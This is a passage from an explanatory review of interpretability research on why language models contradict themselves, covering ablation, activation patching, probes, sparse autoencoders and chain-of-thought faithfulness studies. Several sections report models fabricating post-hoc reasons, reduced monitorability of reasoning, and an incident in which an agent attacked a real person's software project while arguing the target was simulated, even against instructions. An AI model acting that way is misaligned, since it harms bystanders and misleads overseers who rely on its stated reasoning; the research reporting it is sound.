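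They switched off one attention head or MLP layer at a time by setting its output to zero, a method called zero-ablation, and measured the effect on the logit of the correct token t:

importance(c, t) = (logit_t before − logit_t after) / logit_t before

Here c is the component. They then built a minimal set of components for each token by adding the most important ones first until they had recovered at least 90% of the original logit. To compare a short answer with a long one, they divided the number of components the two sets shared by the total number of distinct components in them. Because answers can be several tokens long and worded differently, they matched the most similar tokens and averaged the results.

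The overlap between the components behind the two answers was 0.316 for facts that were right in both formats and 0.272 for facts that were right in only one. If each answer relied on 100 components, the two would share about 48 in the first case and 43 in the second. Similarity was also higher in the first case on five other measures, and the differences were statistically significant. But the gap is small, and even when both answers were right, they relied on largely different components.

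A simple classifier could use the six measures to predict whether a pair was consistent. The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of up to 78% and its introduction adds an AUC of 0.85, but the section on the experiment reports 76% and 0.81. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random consistent pair above a random inconsistent one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and an accuracy of 50% on these pairs. One measure alone, how similarly the two answers ranked the attention heads by importance, had an AUC of 0.83, about as high as the classifier using all six.

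The evidence from Obaid ul Islam and colleagues does not establish their claim that inconsistency "stems from" different internal processing. They removed components to measure their importance, but never changed the overlap in components to see whether the answers would agree. A fact being well known might lead to both stable components and right answers, without either causing the other.

The way importance is measured may also account for part of the difference. Importance is measured for the correct token, but the model answered one prompt in every inconsistent pair wrongly. For the Einstein biography, the method would look for components that support 1879 in a run where the model wrote 1897. Those components would probably not match the ones behind a correct answer. Measuring support for 1897 instead would not solve the problem, because the two sets of components would then be measured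 against different answers. A fairer comparison would use pairs of prompts that differ just as much in length and topic but both lead to the right answer, then test whether low overlap predicts a failure on a third prompt.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues acknowledge that zero-ablation, which sets activations to zero, can be less precise than replacing them with activations from another prompt. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that changing one place at a time can miss interactions between components. The classifier is also of little use as a warning system, because it needs both answers and the correct one, and anyone who has all three can compare them directly.

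So the overlap accompanies the disagreement, and nobody has shown that it explains it. The analysis does not reveal why the model writes 1897.

### The same fact in different languages

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an explanation. It tested two older open multilingual models, LLaMA2 with 7 billion weights and BLOOM with 560 million, on 2,619 facts in up to twelve languages. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 answered "Toronto", although its middle layers had favoured "Ottawa".

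Wang and colleagues saw this using the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into token scores as if the network ended there. In LLaMA2, the right answer began to climb the ranking at about layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. From about layer 28 of 32, the English word fell while the word in the question's language kept rising. When the model failed, the right answer usually still climbed in the middle layers, but a wrong word in the question's language overtook it near the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the fact but lost it when switching languages.

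They then tried to repair the failure by replacing the last layers with a single linear step:

f(h_n) = W h_n + b ≈ h_N

Here h_n and h_N are the lists of activations at layer n and after the final layer. The researchers estimated W and b for each language from questions the model had answered correctly, using 25 for each type of fact. The new output was computed from f(h_n), so errors introduced in the final layers no longer affected it.

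| | LLaMA2 before | LLaMA2 after | BLOOM before | BLOOM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 71.5% | 76.1% | 43.2% | 51.7% |
| Consistency between languages | 70.4% | 75.5% | 54.2% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy in English | 81.4% | 85.1% | 46.8% | 58.2% |
| Accuracy in Chinese | 53.9% | 61.4% | 35.5% | 43.9% |

This is better evidence than overlap, because Wang and colleagues changed the suspected part of the computation and the answers improved. Translating the questions into English and the answers back lowered LLaMA2's accuracy sharply, to 53.9%, so the benefit did not come simply from using English.

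The results for English complicate the explanation. LLaMA2's middle layers already work mostly with English words, so English questions should need little or no switch, yet accuracy in English rose by 3.7 points. Chinese and Japanese gained about twice as much, as the explanation would predict. In BLOOM, English gained more than any other language. BLOOM's middle layers mix several languages, so English may need a switch there too. The last layers might also reduce accuracy more generally, an effect the shortcut would avoid.

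The gains may also be somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues chose the layer and other settings that gave the highest accuracy, and they tested the shortcut on all the facts, including those they had used to build it. Their consistency score counts shared right answers, so it tends to rise with accuracy. The study probably identifies one cause of disagreement between languages in LLaMA2, but most of the errors remained after the repair.

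Other models behave this way too. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tested newer models in 13 languages on 10,000 facts about countries and found that they often failed to transfer knowledge from one language to another.

### Copying activations between prompts

Researchers can test causes more directly with activation patching, copying activations from one run of a model into another. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) applied this to models that judged logical arguments. The researchers trained a short prefix of artificial inputs that changed the model's verdict when placed before the prompt. They then copied activations from a run without the prefix into a run with it and measured how much of the change disappeared, on a scale where 1 means all of it.

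In 24 cases with a Gemma model, copying the activations for the entire original prompt at one layer gave a score of 0.786. Copying only the argument's activations gave about zero, and copying only those at the position just before the answer gave 0.012. The prefix therefore changed the verdict largely by changing how the model processed the rest of the prompt. This result is causal but broad, because the prompt also contained instructions and answer labels, which the researchers did not patch separately.

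A successful patch can also be less informative than it looks. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used prompts that gave a word a new meaning and later asked about it. The new meaning was harder to retrieve when the word was familiar than when it had few associations. Copying activations from the easier prompt into the harder one at three positions closed nearly all of the gap. But two of those positions were where the prompts' words differed, and patching them in an early layer is almost the same as changing the words.

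The same would be true of the housing chatbot. If researchers copied the early activations for "make a deduction" into the tenant's question and the answer changed to the landlord's, they would mostly have confirmed that the wording matters. Copying the activations for "paint", which occurs in both questions, would be more informative. If that changed the answer, the different wording must have altered how the model processed that shared word.

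## Contradictory answers and the reasons a model gives for them

Copying activations takes access to the weights and a good deal of work. The tenant could more simply read the chatbot's reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer. If that text is faithful to the process that produced the answer, comparing the reasoning behind the "no" with the reasoning behind the "yes" should show where they diverge.

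It is hard to tell from a single answer whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, but comparing contradictory answers helps. A bias that nobody could spot in one chain of thought may become obvious next to the chain of thought for the opposite question.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Researchers used to provoke unfaithful reasoning by planting a hint in the prompt or an error in the chain of thought. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for it in questions without such prompting. They asked models whether X is bigger, later or further south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped, so one answer should be yes and the other no.

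They built 4,834 such pairs from 29 kinds of facts, such as the lengths of books and the latitudes of lakes. They chose fairly obscure items to make the questions hard, and had a language model throw out ambiguous ones. Fifteen models from six developers then reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
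- Over all questions of the same type, the model's share of yes answers was at least five points away from 50%. Half of the right answers were yes, so this indicates a lean.
- The question that the model got wrong more often was the one whose right answer went against the lean.

In 198 of 200 runs, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. The same reasoning gives a yes when the two names are swapped, but the model still said no in 126 of 200 runs, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 37%. Either argument might satisfy someone who read only that one, but neither includes the order of the names as a factor, though it was the only difference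 between the two questions.

The table shows the rates for some of the models and the two most common patterns among their unfaithful pairs. A pair can have both patterns or neither.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Of these, altered facts | Of these, switched arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51.2% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76.2% | 28.1% |
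| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 35.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14.3% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% | 100% | 0% |

The rate in the last row represents two pairs. When the same model could think for up to 64,000 tokens, its rate rose to 0.25%. It had often declined to answer for lack of information on the smaller budget, but with more tokens it came up with reasons to give a definite answer.

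The lowest rates may reflect ambiguous questions rather than a hidden lean in the model. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous, which is more than the total rate of several models. For instance, Claude gave contradictory answers about whether the city of Mérida is smaller than Pavlohrad, but sources put Mérida's area at either 27 or 59 square kilometres. A rate of 13% is much too high for ambiguity to explain.

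Gemini switched arguments in its answers about the river. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking altered facts when it placed each of the films *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran* after the other. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it put *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 for one question and after 1999 for the other. Asked directly for the date five times, it gave years from 1987 to 2013, so it was evidently guessing. It noted some uncertainty in 32% of its chains of thought but never in its final replies. A user who could read the reasoning would sometimes learn that the date was uncertain, but not that the model kept guessing dates that made the answer yes.

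### Whether the answer comes before the reasons

Arcuschin and colleagues think that the wording of a question makes the models lean towards yes or no, and that the models then construct reasons to fit. They also offer an alternative explanation, which is that changing the wording may change which facts a model recalls, just as a model can recall a fact when asked about it in one direction but miss it when asked in the other. In that case, the chain of thought would accurately describe how the model reached its answer from the facts it recalled, even though it contained factual errors.

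Some of the contradictions do not fit the rival explanation, that recall depends on wording. In the median model, 18% of unfaithful pairs had switched arguments and no altered facts, so the model had recalled the same facts both times and used them differently. But another 52% had altered facts alone. Arcuschin and colleagues treat it as significant that the recalled value is right for one order and wrong for the other, but this is weak evidence because recall that depends on wording would produce the same pattern.

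The researchers also fitted probes to the activations of one model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its activations. These probes used activations from before the reasoning began to predict how often the model would say yes to a given type of question. On types of facts not used to fit it, the best probe accounted for about 67% of the variation. So part of the model's tendency towards yes or no is already present before it writes any reasoning.

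This result is suggestive, but it covers only 58 question types, and the researchers picked the best probe from many layers and positions. It also doesn't quite rule out the rival explanation, because the model's lean would also be predictable in advance if a certain type of question reliably led it to recall certain facts. Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not settled the direction of causality, and suggest changing the activations to see whether the answers change.

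Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this in five small open models. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and recorded the activations x at the last token before the reasoning. From these they computed a direction w, the average before a yes minus the average before a no:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

On most tasks, the alignment between a new question's activations and w predicted the final answer very well, with an AUC above 0.9. The exception was logical deduction, where the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Chain of thought tended to help the models most on that task, presumably because they worked out the answer while writing.

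The next step was to add a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model generated:

x′ = x + αw

The intervention often flipped the answer, more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. The reasoning changed to match. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, but after the intervention it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the reasoning had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow from them.

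So a model can invent facts to support an answer it has been pushed towards. It is less clear whether this happens without the push. Cox and colleagues kept pushing the model throughout its reasoning, so their experiment does not isolate a decision made beforehand, and the same method rarely flipped a reasoning model's answers. The written reasoning can also affect the answer. Every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms when its reasoning was replaced with misleading reasoning, although replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task.

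Changing the order of the questions is a simpler way to detect after-the-fact reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) asked models whether a conclusion still held after some new information, and then whether that information had weakened it. A model that has just said the conclusion no longer holds can deduce from that answer that the information weakened it. When the order was reversed, accuracy on the question about weakening fell in most of the six open models tested, so part of their apparent understanding had come from the answer they had already given.

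### Right answers with the wrong explanation

The reasons a model gives can be wrong even when its answer is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. The researchers used attribution graphs, which map how parts of a network influence one another, and found two parallel calculations. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. If the estimate is off by less than five, the only possible answer is 95.

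When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. The explanation need not be an attempt to deceive, but it would mislead an engineer trying to find out why the model got another sum wrong, because she would look for a mistake in the carrying.

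That explanation came after the answer, but Arcuschin and colleagues found gaps in reasoning that came before correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem was to find every n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though it had shown no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step clearly invalid.

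### Faithfulness in the models of 2026

The models that Arcuschin and colleagues compared date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reason more faithfully. Most of what is known about them comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October. They separate three ways for a chain of thought to be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

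| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model makes up reasons for an answer it has already settled on | Add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra steps, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove the reasoning and see whether performance drops as expected |
| The exact choice of words carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops |

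None of the three companies reports results for all of these. OpenAI disclosed in September that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Monitorability is how well someone reading the reasoning can catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's tests also suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. Anthropic's automated audits still find unfaithful thinking, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover faithfulness systematically. The company describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible but harder to monitor than that of its past models.

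The companies use different tests, so their disclosures don't show which model's reasons are the most faithful, or whether reasons have become more faithful overall. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought. This bears on contradictions because when a model needs to write down less, more of what determines its answer can be hidden from readers.

More reasoning does not reliably remove biases either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with matched models that did not reason, on 30 items that test for cognitive biases such as anchoring. The reasoning models were slightly more biased, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few items, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from reasoning.

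Users may not be able to read the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold the raw text, for example that competitors could train on it. Arcuschin and colleagues had to exclude OpenAI's reasoning models because their reasoning wasn't public. For the tenant, this secrecy adds to the opacity caused by any unfaithfulness in the text.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

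A model's actions can also contradict what it says when asked. The most serious known example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. Its reasoning described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

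In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, like those agents rely on when a task is too long for their context window, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then let the model continue its task, and separately asked it about the same situation.

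After about four insertions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 insertions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. This mismatch between what the model said and what it did comes from the replays, since in the live test the model had described its targets as simulated.

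Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since this gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, so its restraint may not carry over to real work.

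Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and counted them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 used the most. For example, it took instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. Carelessness alone should have produced mistakes in both directions. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning when it investigated its own incidents.

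A less dramatic possibility, which may account for part of the gap, is that the model doesn't consider harm while working on the task. Among the runs in which a model attacked, between 11% and 57% included any explicit reasoning about real harm, depending on the model. A question about harm puts the subject into the prompt, whereas a long technical task does not, so the model may fail to apply a judgement it would make if asked, much as another model fails to retrieve Einstein's birth year in a biography. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the information about training needed to check this.

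One could test this by asking the model about harm in the middle of the task, leaving its answer in the context, and letting it continue. If the attacks mostly stopped, the judgement had been missing, but if they went on as before, something was overriding it.

Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning. It also helped them interpret good behaviour. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the full attack in 60% of runs, and when it did not, the reasons it gave were mainly practical obstacles. Claude Opus 5 attempted it in 1%, and otherwise mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If those reasons are faithful, removing the obstacles would make Mythos 5 more dangerous but have little effect on Opus 5.

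### What comparing answers can expose

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for spotting an unreliable answer than for confirming a reliable one. An obvious error in the reasoning is grounds to distrust the answer, but reasoning that looks sound may omit what determined the answer. Comparing answers to linked questions can catch some of these omissions without access to the network's internals.

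The comparison need not stop at two questions. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave 12 models sets of items, such as 20 to put in order of time, and asked about every pair in both directions. If a model says that A came before B, B before C, and C before A, no timeline can fit its answers, although each answer looks fine alone. To score this, the researchers draw an arrow from the earlier item to the later one for each answer, find an order that fits most of the arrows, and count those that still point backwards:

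I = E_rev / (N(N − 1)/2)

E_rev is the number of backward arrows and N is the number of items. A model that always replied "before" would score 100%, because each pair would have arrows in both directions. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so the score uses an approximate order, and the true inconsistency may be somewhat lower.

None of the models was fully consistent. On the three sets of dates, DeepSeek R1 scored between 1% and 10%, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored between 24% and 27%. In another test, the models received ten relationships in a family of 11 people and had to work out the rest. OpenAI's o4-mini got 2% wrong and DeepSeek R1 about 10%. In one case, R1 identified the same person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

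Such scores show that something is wrong and sometimes hint at the cause. On the map positions of American cities, the small Llama model scored 82% for east–west comparisons and only 26% for north–south. Lin and colleagues attribute this to negative longitudes, saying that models get confused about whether −82 is east or west of −91. This can't be the full explanation, because a model that made this mistake every time would draw a perfectly consistent mirror image of the map and so score zero. The model must make the mistake in some comparisons and not in others, but the scores are not enough to explain why.

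Lin and colleagues regard consistency as a precondition of interpretability, because a model that contradicts itself cannot give a stable explanation. This is reasonable only if the explanation has to come from the model's own words, because people can also find explanations by other means. The two-rule chatbot, for example, is completely understandable even though it contradicts itself.

Comparing answers also misses any hidden factor that biases linked answers in the same direction. Suppose the housing chatbot is biased towards landlords. The tenant asks whether her landlord may keep the deposit, and it says yes. She asks whether he has to return it, and it says no. The two answers are consistent, and both chains of thought cite a plausible rule about wear and tear. Someone would have to check the answers against the law, or look inside the network, to discover the bias.

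## Tracing a disagreement to a cause inside the network

Looking inside a network is slow and often inconclusive, so anyone who wants to know why two answers disagree should first try tests that need only prompts and replies. If the housing chatbot's answers about faded paint differ only because of a random draw, its activations will differ at every token after the draw, and a researcher could spend weeks studying differences that the draw caused.

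### Tests from the outside

The first step is to save both inputs in full, including the system prompt. After that, each test can rule out a possible cause. The table covers a case where the tenant gets a no and the landlord gets a yes.

| Test | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat both prompts with greedy decoding on deterministic software | Each prompt keeps its own answer | Sampling, rounding and other users' traffic |
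| Remove the system prompt, retrieved documents and earlier messages | The answers still differ | Added or hidden context |
| Swap one phrase at a time between the two questions | Only "make a deduction" changes the answer | The other differences in wording, at least on their own |
| Reverse the landlord's question: "Must I return the whole deposit?" | His yes becomes a no | A general lean towards yes |

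If removing the added text makes the answers agree, an engineer can restore half of it, check whether the disagreement returns, and keep halving the part that contains the cause. If one of sixteen retrieved documents is responsible, this takes four rounds. If almost any rewording can flip the answer, the model probably scores "yes" and "no" nearly equally, and no particular phrase is responsible. For a question of fact, the engineer can also paste a reliable source into the prompt. If the model then answers both versions of the question correctly, it can use the fact, so the problem is in storing or retrieving it.

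Only the operator can switch on deterministic serving, but the tenant can ask each question many times instead. Suppose she gets "no" in 17 of 20 replies to her own wording and 4 of 20 replies to the landlord's. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in 10,000 such tests.

Researchers with full access to the weights need these comparisons too. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures are difficult or impossible to detect without comparing a model's responses to different inputs. But while comparisons can establish that "make a deduction" flips the answer, they can't establish what the network does with the phrase. Knowing that might help researchers predict what else would flip the answer.

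### Five tools for looking inside

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, separates methods that locate the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour from methods that act on those parts to change it. Researchers do most of the locating with five tools, some of which can also change behaviour.

| Tool | Input | Operation | Output | Typical failure |
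|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from many labelled examples | Fit a simple formula that predicts the label | A score for each new input | It finds information that the model does not use |
| Ablation | One prompt and a component | Switch the component off and rerun the model | The change in the logits | The model reacts to the unnatural gap, or other components compensate |
| Activation patching | Two prompts with different answers | Copy an activation from one run into the other | The share of the difference that the copy restores | The result holds only for that pair of prompts |
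| Sparse autoencoder | A large collection of activations | Rewrite each list of activations as a few features | The features active in a given run | The features have wrong labels, or the important one is missing |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and a more readable copy of the network | Trace how features influence each other | A diagram of possible steps | The copy takes steps that the original does not |

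Ablation and patching can work on single neurons, the smallest units of an MLP layer, but these are hard to interpret. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to separate them. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations as x̂. Training minimises this quantity:

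‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which only about ten were active at a time. Training does not name the features, so people or language models label them afterwards, usually by looking at texts that activate them. To test a label, researchers can set a feature to a chosen strength, add back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and let the model continue.

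In 2024, many language models said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. In an early, well-known attempt to trace this error, the non-profit lab Transluce examined the neurons in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using descriptions of them that a language model had written. When the Llama model compared the two numbers, neurons with descriptions about Bible verses and about dates such as September 11 were active. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off the Bible neurons, the model gave the right answer.

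The experiment is good evidence that these neurons contributed to the mistake. The Bible explanation is less certain because it depends on the descriptions of the neurons. Neurons that respond to verse numbers might also respond to software versions or numbered paragraphs, where 9.11 also follows 9.8. One could check this by measuring how active the neurons are on each kind of text.

### A patching example with numbers

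*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives a simple example of activation patching. An activation from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" replaces the corresponding activation while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer in this context.

A researcher can run the same experiment on the Einstein failure, using two prompts about one fact. Suppose the model writes the year as two tokens, "18" followed by "79" or "97", and the researcher makes both runs end in the same words, "Einstein was born in 18". Let d be the logit of "79" minus the logit of "97". Any values given for d are invented.

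| Run | Logit of "79" | Logit of "97" | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Biography | 6.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Biography, with one attention head's output copied from the direct question | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |

The share of the gap that the patch restores is:

R = (d_patched − d_wrong) / (d_right − d_wrong) = (0.6 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.4

The patch restores 40% of the gap, and because d is now positive, greedy decoding gives 1879. The researcher can conclude that the head's output differs between these two runs in a way that affects the year, and that replacing it is enough to correct this biography. This is more than the researcher could learn from the overlap between the components behind short and long answers.

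She can't conclude that the other components account for the remaining 60%. Components interact, so patching all the others might restore a fifth of the gap or all of it. The result also doesn't show that the fault began in this head. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching finds where a signal takes effect during a run, which can be a place that only passes the signal on. The head may also be unnecessary for the right answer. To test this, she could copy its output in the other direction, from the biography into the direct question. If d fell only from 3.0 to 2.8, other components would be able to supply the year without this head.

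It is also unclear whether the head carries the year itself or a general signal to recall a date. To test this, the researcher could copy the head's output from a direct question about Marie Curie, who was born in 1867, into the run on Einstein's biography. If the model then wrote 1879, the signal would be general, but if the logit of "67" rose, the head would probably be carrying the year. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) argues more broadly that the choice of the second prompt essentially defines what a patching experiment tests. Its experiments on multiple-choice questions change either the letter of the correct option or its content, and each change tests something different.

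Patching also needs controls. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a 2026 study of why telling a model not to do something can backfire, includes a check that a run with nothing patched reproduces the original probability exactly. Without deterministic software, this check could fail, and a researcher might mistake a rounding difference for the effect of a patch.

Another control is to patch the same number of tokens at random. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) did this when comparing two versions of a prompt. Patching two selected groups of tokens closed 16.2% of the gap in probabilities between the two versions in a Gemma model and 19.3% in a DeepSeek model, leaving more than four fifths of the gap in each. Across the experiments, the selected tokens closed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the gap as random ones, so the choice of tokens clearly mattered.

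### Familiar names and invented answers

Researchers can use attribution graphs to find candidates for patching. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made them for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that used 30 million features instead of neurons. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added error terms wherever the replacement's activations differed from the original's. They then calculated how strongly the features influenced each other and the output, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by strengthening or suppressing features in that model.

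One case in the study is a real inconsistency. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Since it apparently could not name a correct paper in either case, it should have said so both times.

Lindsey and colleagues had already found a likely reason using simpler questions. Haiku gave basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, but replied that it had no record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin. In the graphs, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default in any chat, and unfamiliar names strengthened it. For Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed this group, so Haiku could answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly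 random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

The name Karpathy also weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, while Batson's activated none. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. So the familiar name probably led Haiku to respond as if it had the answer. If so, invented answers should be most common for people who are well known but about whose work the model has little information, which anyone can test without looking inside the model.

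Some experiments did not go as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than they normally vary to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. A disagreement involves at least two prompts, so the method may have to succeed twice. The graphs also take attention patterns as given rather than explaining them. If the housing chatbot answers the landlord differently because "deduction" makes some attention heads attend to other words, a graph would show the effects of that shift but not its cause.

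### A disagreement about X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, investigated and repaired a disagreement in MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. On a set of 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, rewording the question flipped 14.6% of the answers.

For one image, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?", which means fluid around the lungs, but no to "Is pleural fluid present?". The margin, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", fell from 8.75 to −0.625. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature, number 3818 in layer 17, whose activation rose from 0 to 268 between the two wordings. Undoing this increase raised the margin to 2.0, which restored 28% of the gap and changed the answer back to yes.

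For comparison, patching ten random features restored 8% on average. But the features chosen barely changed between the two questions, so there was almost nothing to copy, and it is odd that patching them restored anything at all. A fairer comparison would use features that changed about as much as feature 3818.

The label they gave the feature is also doubtful. In tests with another image, the feature was strongly active for questions about whether something was present and inactive for questions about whether it could be ruled out, so they concluded that the feature responds to this difference in framing. But both questions about fluid ask whether fluid is present, and the feature was active for only one of them. They patched only this one example and describe the analysis as a case study, not a complete explanation.

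The repair is better established. Sadanandan and Behzadan used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones, here about 0.1% of the total. They first trained the model only to give the same answer to both wordings. It learned to say yes to everything, which made it perfectly consistent and no more accurate than guessing. They then also rewarded correct answers:

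L = L_consistency + λL_accuracy

L_consistency measures how far apart the model's probabilities are for the two wordings, L_accuracy penalises a low probability for the right answer, and λ was 1. After training on 500 pairs of questions, the share of flipped answers fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. On a Spanish collection of X-rays not used in training, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose slightly.

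They had trained layers 15 to 19 because the suspicious feature was in layer 17. Then they tried other layers and measured how much the margin changed between wordings on a separate set of questions.

| Layers trained | Average change in margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 |

All three versions eliminated the flips on these questions, and training the early layers steadied the margin most. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early changes stop the sensitivity to wording from developing, whereas later ones have to correct it. They may be right, but the result also means that the diagnosis did not identify the best place for the repair. The training needed only pairs of questions and the right answers, so it did not require knowing about feature 3818. In this case, opacity was hardly an obstacle to making the model more consistent.

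Pres and colleagues want developers to train models directly for consistency, and on a much larger scale. They regard many existing techniques, including some for making models more factual, as special cases of this approach. Developers would not need to diagnose each contradiction with this approach either, but the model that said yes to everything shows the risk of making consistency the only goal.

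### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

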